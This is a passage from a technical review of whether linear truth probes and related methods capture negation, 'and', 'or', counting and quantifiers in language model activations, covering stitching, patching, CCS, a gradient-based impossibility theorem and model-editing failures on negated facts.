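Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other, a technique called stitching, to find out what fine-tuning had changed. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, both OLMo 2 and Apertus still judged negated statements well. With the first 16 layers from the base model, the improvement disappeared, and d′ fell to 0.38 in OLMo 2 and −0.94 in Apertus. The important changes were therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16 of 32.

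Laubrock used patching to find which parts of the prompt carried the improvement, running the base model but replacing its activations at certain tokens in one layer with the fine-tuned model's. At layer 16, replacing the activations after the statement (at the instruction to answer and the word "Answer:") was enough to fully repair both base models.

OLMo 2 and Apertus differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, replacing only the statement's activations at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, replacing only the statement's activations never produced more than 23%, while replacing the activations after the statement produced 96% at layer 10. Replacing the statement's activations alone produced at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

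The result for OLMo 2 suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model represents a negated statement, not just how it turns that representation into an answer. All the layers above the replacement came from the base model, so they could already use the improved representation. Laubrock then put the statement before the question, so that the model processed the statement before it received the task. The statement's activations at layer 12 still produced 75% of the improvement.

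The fine-tuning data for both models included over 2,000 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, although Laubrock did not test whether these caused the improvement. In a separate experiment, Laubrock also found that a similar number of examples can make a model's answers better or worse. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. On other newspaper texts, the model's answers became much better, with a d′ of 2.18 compared with −0.06 after training on random labels. On short chat messages, however, d′ fell to −0.58, because different features mark AI-written text in news and in chat. A probe trained on the chat messages still had a d′ of 1.32, close to its value before fine-tuning. Training a model to answer correctly on material people can label may therefore make it answer wrongly on other material, even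 though the relevant information can still be decoded.

### What a perfect probe for negated statements shows

Laubrock concludes from the perfect probes that every model had combined the fact with the negation by the end of the prompt, but this does not follow, because the probes were trained only on negated statements. In the example about Paris, the negated sentence is true when the city and country do not belong together and false when they do. A probe trained only on such sentences can therefore be perfectly accurate by detecting whether the city and country belong together and giving the opposite answer, even if the model made no use of "not".

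For the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, the correct answers are better evidence that the models combined the two. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes cannot show whether the base model computed the truth of the negated statement but failed to use it, or never computed it. The patching results suggest that OLMo 2 did not represent it properly, at least at the statement itself. A probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would be more informative, because it could not rely on association. If that probe were also perfect in the base version of Apertus, it would greatly strengthen the case that the model represented the truth but used it incorrectly when answering.

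Even then, the model might not use the direction that the probe found. Laubrock shifted activations at the end of the prompt along the direction separating true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this moved answers the expected way, and by more than most control directions did. In the base versions, the effect was no larger than chance could explain. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions in several models that reliably detected a concept but, when added, made the model express that concept less.

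A probe's perfect accuracy on one sentence form therefore shows only that truth can be decoded for that form, not that other forms share the same direction or that the model's answers depend on that direction. Such a probe is of limited use for elicitation because it needs labelled examples of the form. Where people cannot provide those labels, they have to use a probe trained on simpler sentences, which may classify true sentences of the new form as false and false ones as true.

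## Conjunctions, disjunctions, and quantified and counting claims

Many claims that people want to check contain more logic than a single "not". Someone guarding the vault might ask whether the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera is working, or whether all the doors are locked. Probes trained on simple statements usually rank statements joined by "and" well and those joined by "or" somewhat less well, but they fail on statements that require counting more than two things. No published experiments appear to have tested truth probes on "all", "some" or "no". The good results for "and" are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe can achieve them even if the model never computes what "and" implies.

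### Scoring well without computing "and"

"And" and "or" are easier for a linear probe than the negations in the four sentences about Paris. In the table, 1 means that a part is true and 0 that it is false.

| A | B | Average | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (1) | Rome is in Italy (1) | 1 | True | True |
| Paris is in France (1) | Rome is in Japan (0) | 0.5 | False | True |
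| Paris is in Japan (0) | Rome is in Italy (1) | 0.5 | False | True |
| Paris is in Japan (0) | Rome is in Egypt (0) | 0 | False | False |

The two parts of a true conjunction have a higher average truth value than those of any false conjunction, and the two parts of a false disjunction have a lower average than those of any true disjunction. A probe that measures only this average therefore has an AUROC of 1 on each kind of sentence separately, although it gives "A and B" the same score as "A or B". Such a probe could easily arise by accident, because the activation at the final full stop contains information from both clauses. If the truth of each clause shifts the activation along the same direction, the two shifts add up.

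A probe that uses only one of the two parts can still do fairly well, depending on how often each of the four combinations of true and false parts occurs. Marks and Tegmark built 1,500 conjunctions about cities, worded "It is the case both that … and that …", and 1,500 disjunctions, worded with "either that … or that …". They wanted half of the sentences in each set to be true and the truth of each part to be independent of the other. For conjunctions, they therefore made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, which gives roughly 50% of sentences with two true parts, 41% with one and 9% with none. For disjunctions they used a probability of 0.29, which gives roughly 9% with two true parts, 41% with one and 50% with none.

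A probe that reads only the second part of a conjunction wrongly labels the conjunction true when only that part is true, which happens in about 21% of the sentences. The table compares this probe with two others on each set. Its figures are for noiseless readings and a cut-off halfway between the readings for true and false simple statements.

| What the probe reads | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
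| One part only | 0.79 | 79% |
| The average of both parts | 1 | about 79% |
| The truth of the whole sentence | 1 | 100% |

The averaging probe is less accurate than its AUROC suggests because sentences with one true part lie exactly at the cut-off, so small variations push about half of them to the wrong side. Accuracy can therefore reveal averaging when AUROC does not, unless the experimenter chooses a separate cut-off for each connective (0.75 for "and" and 0.25 for "or").

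A better test checks whether the effect of one part depends on the other. If B is false, "A and B" is false whatever A is, so changing A should make no difference. The test uses the average raw score, *w* · *h*, for each of the four combinations of truth values, rather than the probability, because σ compresses large values.

| What the probe reads | Rise when A becomes true, if B is true | Rise when A becomes true, if B is false |
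|---|---|---|
| The average of both parts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The truth of "A and B" | 1 | 0 |
| The truth of "A or B" | 0 | 1 |

The words "and" and "or" may shift every score, but this cancels out because each figure is a difference between sentences with the same connective. Passing the test would show that the model combined the parts correctly, at least for familiar facts. To show that truth is compositional, an experimenter would also have to alter the activations of one clause, as Schouten and colleagues did with premises, and check that the value of the whole sentence changed only when it should. The existing experiments on "and" and "or" report overall scores but neither of these comparisons.

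### From simple statements to "and" and "or"

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements about the same six topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 for both connectives on every topic. They argue that the task requires the model to judge both parts, understand the connective and apply it. The scores do not establish that the model understands or applies the connective, because a probe that reads the average truth of the two parts would also score above 0.5. A probe that ignores half of each sentence would too, if the mix of cases is the same as in the sentences about cities.

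The probes did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. This difference is more informative, because averaging alone would not produce it if the two sets mirror each other. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret. One possible reason is that "either … or" can mean "one or the other but not both", in which case a sentence with two true parts is false.

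However, this ambiguity can lower a probe's score by only a limited amount. In the disjunctions about cities, about 17% of the true sentences have two true parts. Suppose a model always treated "or" as exclusive and a probe perfectly detected which sentences the model classified as true. The probe would rank the other 83% of true sentences above every false one and tie the 17% with the false ones, so its AUROC would be 0.83 + 0.17/2, or about 0.91. If a probe scores well below this on a similar set, the exclusive reading cannot be the only cause.

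Bao's team took its compound statements from *Truth is Universal*. In a discussion of that work, Bürger said that the general direction *g*, learned from simple affirmative and negated statements, works reasonably well on statement types missing from its training data, though he accepted that *g* might be a combination of several features. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and likewise found good transfer across most domains. But an overall score for logical truth doesn't show how a probe handles each connective.

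One result suggests that models do more than average the two statements in a conjunction. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues measured the share of total variation in activations that lay along the truth direction for each task. It was 29% for conjunctions about cities, 17% for simple statements and 14% for negated ones. If the model only averaged two independent statements, the variation due to truth should shrink at least as much as the variation due to which cities they mention, so the share should not rise. But the opening words "It is the case both that" might also make truth more prominent in the activations, whether or not the model computes "and".

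This kind of prominence could also explain why, in *How well do truth probes generalise*, probes trained on conjunctions about cities transferred surprisingly well to other data. A commenter there had no good explanation for this result. If truth stands out more than other features in these sentences, a probe trained on them is less likely to pick up something else.

The truth of "and" statements is decodable from language models' activations, and its representation is largely shared with simple statements. The same holds for "or" statements, but transfer between them and simple statements is weaker. Nobody has shown that the representation is compositional in either case.

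### CCS on compound sentences

A forum post describes about 500 runs of CCS on Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, using compound sentences that combine answers to TruthfulQA questions. Each prompt contains a question about whether the right answer is "both" of two candidates, or one "or" the other, and ends in "True" or "False". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test sentences | CCS trained on simple answers | CCS trained on the same form | Random probe |
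|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Simple | 75.9 | 75.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | "And" | 74.8 | 61.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | "Or" | 63.8 | 61.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Simple | 75.9 | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | "And" | 75.0 | 75.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | "Or" | 61.0 | 60.0 | 55.1 |

The experimenter concluded that CCS probes are unlikely to transfer between simple and compound sentences in Llama 2, and saw some transfer in Llama 3. The results for "and" are more favourable than this conclusion, because in both models, probes trained on simple answers were almost as accurate on conjunctions as on simple answers. Transfer in the other direction failed in Llama 2, where probes trained on conjunctions scored 60.5% on simple answers, no better than random probes.

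Those probes had hardly worked on conjunctions in the first place. A probe trained on simple answers did 13 points better on the same conjunctions, so there was a better direction that CCS didn't find. The main problem in Llama 2 therefore seems to be the search rather than the lack of a direction that simple and compound sentences share. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument that many features can satisfy the CCS losses. It also fits the finding that, in these runs, probes trained on conjunctions in Llama 2 recovered on average only 36% of the questions that probes trained on simple answers consistently got right, compared with 78% in Llama 3.

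CCS performed poorly on disjunctions in both models, regardless of how it was trained. Supervised probes were about 97% accurate on them, so the activations did contain the information needed to classify them. The experimenter suspected that the ambiguity of "or", which the prompts did not resolve, was the cause. Accuracy varied by several points between CCS runs, and there were only six runs per condition for Llama 3 and between 12 and 34 for Llama 2.

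The experimenter also suggested improving CCS by adding a loss that pushes the probability of "A and B" towards the product of the probabilities of A and B. This would be a mistake for related statements. If B restates A and each has a probability of 0.5, their conjunction should also get 0.5, but this loss would push it towards 0.25. Answers to the same question are often related in this way, so a loss based on the bounds for conjunctions would be safer.

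### Counting cities

Counting claims are a harder test. Poulis and colleagues wrote 2,000 statements for each of three tasks, all about which countries cities are in:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Six cities, two countries | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |

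The first task amounts to a conjunction, since "exactly 2" of two cities are in France only if both are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on this task were almost perfect on new examples, and truth became readable at about the same depth as for ordinary conjunctions. Poulis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats the task as a conjunction instead of counting. With five cities, truth became readable only in later layers, as it does for arithmetic, and the best AUROC was about 0.8. The drop came with the third city, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

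Transfer was much worse. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. Probes trained on simple statements about cities also did much worse on the longer lists. The main text describes the two-city task as an exception to this drop in transfer, but the appendices describe transfer to all three counting tasks as low in all four models. The near-perfect score on the two-city task came from probes trained on that task, so it shows that truth can be decoded there, but not that the task shares a representation of truth with other tasks.

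An averaging probe would produce almost exactly this pattern. Suppose the probe trained on two-city lists has learned to read what share of the listed cities are in the named country. For two cities this is enough, since the share is 1 when the statement is true and at most 0.5 when it is false. For the five cities in the example, it is useless:

| Claim about the same five cities | Share in Germany | Truth |
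|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 is in Germany | 0.4 | False |
| Exactly 2 are in Germany | 0.4 | True |
| Exactly 3 are in Germany | 0.4 | False |

The probe gives all three claims the same score. If true and false statements have the same distribution of counts, its AUROC is 0.5, close to the 0.57 that Poulis and colleagues measured. Testing the probe on sentences with "and" or "or" would never reveal this problem, because making another part true cannot make a true sentence false. Testing it on claims with "exactly" does, because they are false when too many cities match as well as when too few do. The low AUROC is therefore a reason to doubt that the probe did well on conjunctions by detecting whether the whole sentence was true.

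### A missing operator or a hard computation

The failure might mean that the model has no representation of "exactly *k*" that connects to its truth direction, which would be a gap in how it represents logic. It might also mean that counting takes more steps than the model can complete before the final full stop, so that there is no clear truth value for any probe to detect. That would be a limit on how much the model can compute while processing the claim.

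Poulis and colleagues argue that the model can do the task because a probe trained on the task scores 0.82. That score doesn't strongly support their claim, because a rough estimate of whether the stated number fits the list might be enough to reach it. They also did not check whether the model answers the counting questions correctly.

Results on arithmetic give some support to the idea that the computation is hard. Probe performance shows the same decline on equations, which contain no quantifiers or connectives. Probes trained on one-step sums did well on one-step sums, much worse on two-step sums, and worse still on three-step sums. Probes trained on two-step sums still scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-step sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new three-step sums. A language model has a fixed number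 of layers in which to compute intermediate results, so it is plausible that both tasks exceed what it can do in one forward pass.

But scores hardly fall as the list grows from three cities to five, whereas they should keep falling if only the number of steps mattered. This suggests that the important change is the loss of the shortcut, and that the model represents number only approximately for any longer list. The longer statements also differ in length and wording, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out these differences as a cause.

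A study of a related task suggests how models might end up with such an approximation. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then asked what one box contained. The models didn't seem to update a record of the boxes after each instruction. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the prompt could tell whether a given object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), but probes for which box held each object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). Earlier states of the box didn't appear in earlier layers either. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once they reach the question.

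Attention gathers information as a weighted average of earlier tokens, so a model reading a list of cities might represent the approximate share that are German more easily than the exact number. This is speculative, since the boxes experiment involved neither counting nor truth. Asking whether the statement was correct did not improve transfer to the counting tasks, which suggests that the problem is not simply that the model counts only when asked.

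An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the model write down each city's country and the running total before the probe reads its verdict. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model use more computation than its layers allow in one pass. If a probe trained on simple facts then worked on five-city claims, the earlier failures would have come from too little computation. If the probe still failed when the model wrote the right total, the model would not be representing its verdicts on counting claims along the same direction as its verdicts on simple facts.

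People may also be able to avoid asking the model to count. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) describes probes that extract simple facts about a text from a model's activations. Given the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they link Greg to "nurse" and Laura to "physicist". The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They stayed faithful to the text in three settings where the model's own answers did not, including attacks that hide instructions in the prompt. An ordinary program could then count the nurses or apply "and" to the extracted facts. So far, the method covers only a fixed list of names and properties, and it extracts what a text states, not what the model learned in training.

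### "All", "some" and "no"

Claims about a list would be a natural place to start testing quantifiers. "All of these cities are in Germany" is a long conjunction, and "Some of these cities are in Germany" is a long disjunction. A probe that reads the share of matching cities would rank both kinds correctly, since "all" is true only at a share of 1 and "some" is false only at 0. It would rank "None of these cities are in Germany" backwards, as happens with "not", because that claim is true only when the share is 0. Claims about open-ended groups, such as "All birds fly", add another difficulty, because there is no list to check and one exception makes the claim false.

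Without such experiments, the closest evidence comes from models' answers. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tested ten vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models read that a table held 20 blocks, 12 red and 8 blue, and had to say whether all or some of the blocks were a given colour. Most of the models did well on "some" and correctly denied that all the blocks were red. But when all 20 blocks were red, many still answered "no", often doing no better than chance. Only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL were nearly perfect in every condition, with images as well as text.

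The correct denials could therefore reflect a tendency to answer "no" to questions with "all". The test also had no question about whether some blocks were red when all of them were. In logic the answer is yes, but in conversation "some" often suggests "not all", just as "or" often suggests "not both". Which reading a model uses would affect any probe whose labels follow the logical one.

Padmanabhan and colleagues then gave the two successful models invented facts, such as that all bears have a certain hormone, and asked whether "my bear" has it. The models were most likely to answer yes when the fact was about "all bears", less likely when it was about "bears" without a quantifier, and least likely when it was about "some bears". Adults and children aged four and over showed the same order in an earlier experiment.

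The activations also reflected these differences. Padmanabhan and colleagues plotted the larger model's activations at the end of sentences such as "Every bear is daxable", where "daxable" is a made-up word. The sentences were largely mixed together in the early layers, but by layer 18 of 36 they were grouped by meaning, with "every" next to "all" and "certain" next to "some". If the model registered only wording, "every bear" and "all bears" should have formed separate groups.

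This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the quantifiers, which it must do before it can judge quantified claims. But it doesn't indicate whether the model marks such claims as true or false, because "daxable" is an invented word and claims that use it can't be checked. The experiments did not cover "no" or test whether the model uses the grouping when it answers. It is therefore unknown whether truth is decodable for quantified claims, let alone shared or compositional.

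### Where to put the "not"

Quantifiers also cause a problem for methods that rely on contrast pairs, even if the model understands quantifiers perfectly. Inserting "not" after the verb in a statement like "Paris is in France" produces its negation. With a quantifier, the result depends on the scope of "not", meaning whether it applies to the whole claim or only to part of it.

"All birds do not fly" can mean that no birds fly. On that reading, both it and "All birds fly" are false, because robins fly and penguins don't. An accurate probe would give each a probability of 0, so they would add up to 0 instead of 1. "Some birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" are both true, so their probabilities would add up to 2. The table shows the total CCS loss for a probe that gives the right answer with complete certainty.

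| Contrast pair | Truth | Sum of probabilities | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds fly / All birds do not fly | False, false | 0 | 1 |
| Some birds fly / Some birds do not fly | True, true | 2 | 2 |
| All birds fly / Not all birds fly | False, true | 1 | 0 |
| Some birds fly / No birds fly | True, false | 1 | 0 |

On the first two pairs, the accurate probe has a higher loss than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every sentence, which has a loss of 0.2. A probe that wrongly accepts "All birds fly" and rejects the other sentence has no loss, so training on such pairs would reward the mistake. The problem arises only for groups with exceptions. Every triangle has three sides, so "All triangles have three sides" and "All triangles do not have three sides" have opposite truth values. An experimenter who tested the method only on definitions might miss the flaw.

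The wording is also ambiguous. People who say "All that glitters is not gold" mean that not everything that glitters is gold. If "All birds do not fly" is read the same way, it is true and the first pair is sound. Whether the two halves are opposites would depend on how the model interprets the sentence, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

Adding "not" to compound and counting claims can also leave their truth value unchanged. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Japan" is false, and so is "Paris is not in France and Rome is not in Japan", which negates both parts. If two of four listed cities are in Germany, then "Exactly 2 are in Germany" and "Exactly 2 are not in Germany" are both true.

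Putting the negation in front, as in "It is not the case that all birds fly", gives a true opposite in all these cases. The usual CCS format, which adds "Yes" or "No" to the question "Do all birds fly?", does too. The faulty pairs can still serve as a looser check on a probe. If there are birds, the probabilities of "All birds fly" and "No birds fly" must add up to at most 1, and those of "Some birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" must add up to at least 1.

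## Can one linear code represent both negation and conjunction?

A model's activations can represent both negation and conjunction, but no experiment has shown that language models compute the truth of a conjunction from the truth of its parts. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, features that respect both operations must all be zero. This theorem concerns how small changes to a model's weights affect its answers, not what a probe can read from its activations, so it does not rule out a linear code for both operations or explain the lack of experimental evidence.

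### Gradients as features

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Chang and colleagues give each statement *q* a score *s*(*q*), such as the log-probability that the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The gradient of the score lists how fast it changes as each weight changes. They use this gradient, φ(*q*), as the statement's feature. For a small change Δθ to the weights,

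change in *s*(*q*) ≈ φ(*q*) · Δθ.

Two statements with opposite gradients change by equal and opposite amounts under every small update. An update that makes a model more confident in a statement should make it less confident in the negation. Chang and colleagues require this of every possible update, so φ(not *p*) must equal −φ(*p*). Coherent probabilities meet this requirement exactly, because P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and the constant 1 has zero gradient.

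Conjunction matters here because chains of facts depend on it. "Marie's mother was born in Lyon" is true if someone is Marie's mother and was born in Lyon. Marie has only one mother, so the claim is equivalent to a single conjunction about her mother.

### Why the features must be zero

The theorem has three conditions:

- Negation flips the sign of a feature: φ(not *p*) = −φ(*p*).
- Repeating a statement changes nothing: φ(*p* and *p*) = φ(*p*).
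- Conjunction is bilinear: φ(*p* and *q*) = *F*(φ(*p*), φ(*q*)), where *F* is linear in each of its two inputs. Multiplying either input by a number therefore multiplies the output by that number.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *u* be the feature of *p*.

1. Since "*p* and *p*" has the same feature as *p*, *F*(*u*, *u*) = *u*.
2. The same rule applies to "not *p*", whose feature is −*u*, so *F*(−*u*, −*u*) = −*u*.
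3. Because *F* is bilinear, *F*(−*u*, −*u*) = (−1)(−1) *F*(*u*, *u*) = *u*.

So *u* = −*u*, which is possible only if *u* = 0. The features of conjunctions are then zero too, because a bilinear function gives zero whenever one input is zero. To a first approximation, no small update could change the score of any statement. Ordinary multiplication has the same problem. It gives 1 × 1 = 1, as "true and true" should be, but it also gives (−1) × (−1) = 1, when "false and false" should be −1.

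Slightly relaxing the rule for negation does not remove the conflict. Suppose the feature of "not *p*" differs from −*u* by at most a fraction ε of the length of *u*, and let *M* be the largest factor by which *F* can stretch a pair of unit vectors. Chang and colleagues show that nonzero features then require

ε (1 + 2*M* + *M*ε) ≥ 2.

If *M* is 1, ε must be at least 0.56, which is a large error. If *M* is 10, an error of about 0.09 satisfies the inequality, but *F* then considerably magnifies small differences between features.

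### Where bilinearity comes from

Chang and colleagues derive the bilinearity of conjunction, which logic does not require, from an assumption they call kernel stability: if a weighted sum of features is zero, then joining every statement in the sum to the same statement *q* must also give zero. They argue that no small update can change the sum of scores corresponding to the original zero sum. If updates could change the sum after *q* was joined to each statement, the result would depend on information that the gradients do not contain. The assumption makes φ(*p* and *q*) a linear function of φ(*p*) for each fixed *q*. Since the order of the two statements doesn't matter, it is also linear in φ(*q*).

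This premise is the most contestable part of the argument, because coherent probabilities violate it. The features of *p* and "not *p*" add up to zero, so kernel stability requires

φ(*p* and *q*) + φ(not *p* and *q*) = 0.

But the laws of probability require

P(*p* and *q*) + P(not *p* and *q*) = P(*q*).

Suppose *p* and *q* are independent, with P(*p*) = 0.7 and P(*q*) = 0.6. Then P(*p* ∧ *q*) = 0.42 and P(¬*p* ∧ *q*) = 0.18. If an update raises P(*q*) to 0.7 without changing P(*p*), they become 0.49 and 0.21. Both rise, but kernel stability requires any rise in one to be matched by a fall in the other. A model that stayed coherent through every update would therefore violate the assumption as soon as an update changed P(*q*).

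The theorem does not rule out such a model. It rules out a fixed bilinear rule that gives the gradient of every conjunction from the gradients of its parts. For independent statements, the correct rule is

gradient of P(*p* and *q*) = P(*q*) × gradient of P(*p*) + P(*p*) × gradient of P(*q*),

which also depends on how probable each part currently is. Chang and colleagues describe their result as a stress test of a deliberately strict requirement. They note that a model can fail it and still spread some updates correctly, for example if training uses only certain directions or if the gradients change along the way.

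### What negation alone requires

Without conjunction, the requirements are consistent. Chang and colleagues also ask that logically unrelated facts have linearly independent features, so that training can change one without changing the others. They prove that the feature of a statement is then a sum of products, each combining a factor for the pair of entities with a factor for the relation:

φ(Paris, is in, France) = sum of *u*(Paris, France) ⊗ *v*(is in).

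The symbol ⊗ means that every number in one factor multiplies every number in the other. Negation reverses the sign of the relation's factor and leaves the other unchanged. In a simple case with one product, if *u*(Paris, France) = (2, 1) and *v*(is in) = 3, the feature for "Paris is in France" is (6, 3). For "Paris is not in France", *v* is −3 and the feature is (−6, −3).

The sign rule is the demanding requirement, and the formula adds no further restriction. The theorem allows any number of products, and with one for each relation, any features that obey the sign rule fit the formula.

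Reversing a relation adds a further condition, because "Anna is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Anna's child" make the same claim and so should have the same feature. Chang and colleagues show that the products then fall into two groups. When the names and relation are reversed, neither factor changes in the first group, while in the second both change sign and the signs cancel.

### Gradients of facts and their negations

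The sign rule does not come close to holding in current models. Chang and colleagues computed gradients for 410 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", scoring the same word after both prompts in a pair ("Paris" in this example). The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Average cosine | Required by the theory |
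|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | −1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.86 | −1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.62 | −1 |

If the gradients for a fact and its negation are equally long and have a cosine of 0.85, an update along the fact's gradient that raises the fact's score by 1 also raises the negation's score by 0.85. The theorem's collapse does not apply to these models, because they fail its condition on negation. In this example, ε would be about 1.9.

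The measurement covers only the last block of layers and the output head, which converts the final activation into word scores. In these layers, any change that makes "Paris" more likely in general will affect both prompts. The measurement also lacks a comparison with unrelated prompts that share an answer, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from the shared word. Since Zhou and colleagues traced many errors on negated prompts to attention in late layers, gradients in the middle layers might look different.

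A separate test supports the use of gradients for small updates. Chang and colleagues changed the weights of layer 10 in Qwen3-4B and compared the actual change in score with the predicted one. The prediction worked well up to a step size of 0.01, where it explained 98% of the variation between prompts, but at 0.1 it explained only 19%.

### Codes that work for activations

A model can mark a true statement as +1 and a false one as −1 along a single direction in its activations. Negation then reverses the sign, and conjunction is

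*a* and *b* = (*a* + *b* + *ab* − 1) / 2.

| *a* | *b* | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 2 | +1 (true) |
| +1 | −1 | (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 2 | −1 (false) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 2 | −1 (false) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1 − 1 + 1 − 1) / 2 | −1 (false) |

The formula comes from a general method in O'Donnell and Tan (2012), *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. The expression (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)/4 equals 1 if both statements are true and 0 otherwise. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the formula. O'Donnell and Tan also prove that every function of such inputs has exactly one polynomial formula in which no variable is squared, so the constant and the terms *a* and *b* can't be removed. A bilinear function of *a* and *b* can contain only the *ab* term, so this conjunction isn't bilinear and the collapse proof doesn't apply to it.

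The *ab* term is a product, like the one that gives truth from association and polarity, so a linear operation cannot compute it. One nonlinear step is enough. Let ReLU(*x*) be *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, a common operation in neural networks. Then

*a* and *b* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 1,

because *a* + *b* is 2 when both statements are true and at most 0 in every other case. A language model could use attention to bring the truth values of two clauses to the final full stop and a feed-forward block to combine them. If it wrote the result along the same direction, a linear probe could read the truth of each clause and of the whole sentence with one set of weights. Whether models actually do this is an empirical question.

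Using 1 for true and 0 for false makes conjunction simpler, since it is just *ab*. But negation becomes 1 − *a*, which contains a constant. *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) avoids the constant by storing a statement and its negation as two coordinates. Grefenstette (2013), in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*, had built a similar code with [1, 0] for true and [0, 1] for false. Negation swaps the two numbers, which is linear, and conjunction is bilinear:

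[*a*, *b*] and [*c*, *d*] = [*ac*, *ad* + *bc* + *bd*].

If two statements have probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the code represents them as [0.7, 0.3] and [0.6, 0.4], and their conjunction as [0.42, 0.58]. It treats the statements as independent, since 0.42 is the product of 0.7 and 0.6. Negation turns [1, 0] into [0, 1] rather than [−1, 0], so the two features don't collapse into one.

This code would not work for gradients, because constants, which are useful in a code for activations, drop out when one looks only at changes. The two coordinates always add up to 1, so an update that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Swapping the coordinates therefore reverses the sign of every change, and the sign rule still applies.

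Quantifiers are harder to handle in Grefenstette's code. He represents a set of things as a list of ones and zeros, and "there exists" is true if the list contains a nonzero number. Doubling every number in the list leaves the answer unchanged, whereas a linear function would double its output. Quantifiers in this scheme therefore need a nonlinear step, which a language model can perform.

### Edits that ignore "not"

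A small change to a model's weights can make its coherent truth values incoherent. Suppose the scores are +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. If an update raises both by 0.1, they become 1.1 and −0.9, which no longer sum to zero.

Model editing changes a few weights to replace one fact with another. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, a fact and its negation had very similar gradients, and editing raised their likelihoods almost in step. After an edit made the models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".

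*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine newer editing methods. A typical edit changed the model's answer about an actress's mother tongue from French to English. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edited answer, with the range across the nine methods.

| Dataset | Edit with "is", test with "is" | Edit with "is", test with "is not" | Edit with "is not", test with "is" |
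|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

In the last column, training a model that her mother tongue is *not* English often made it answer "English". Liu and colleagues conclude that the methods fail on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact the models rarely gave the edited answer after "is not". Some of the other failures may have little to do with editing, since unedited models often ignore "not" when completing a sentence. A true-or-false test partly avoids that problem. On Multi-Counterfact, edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer in 65% to 94% of cases but judged the corresponding statement correctly in only 27% to 37%.

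The problem extends beyond negation. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

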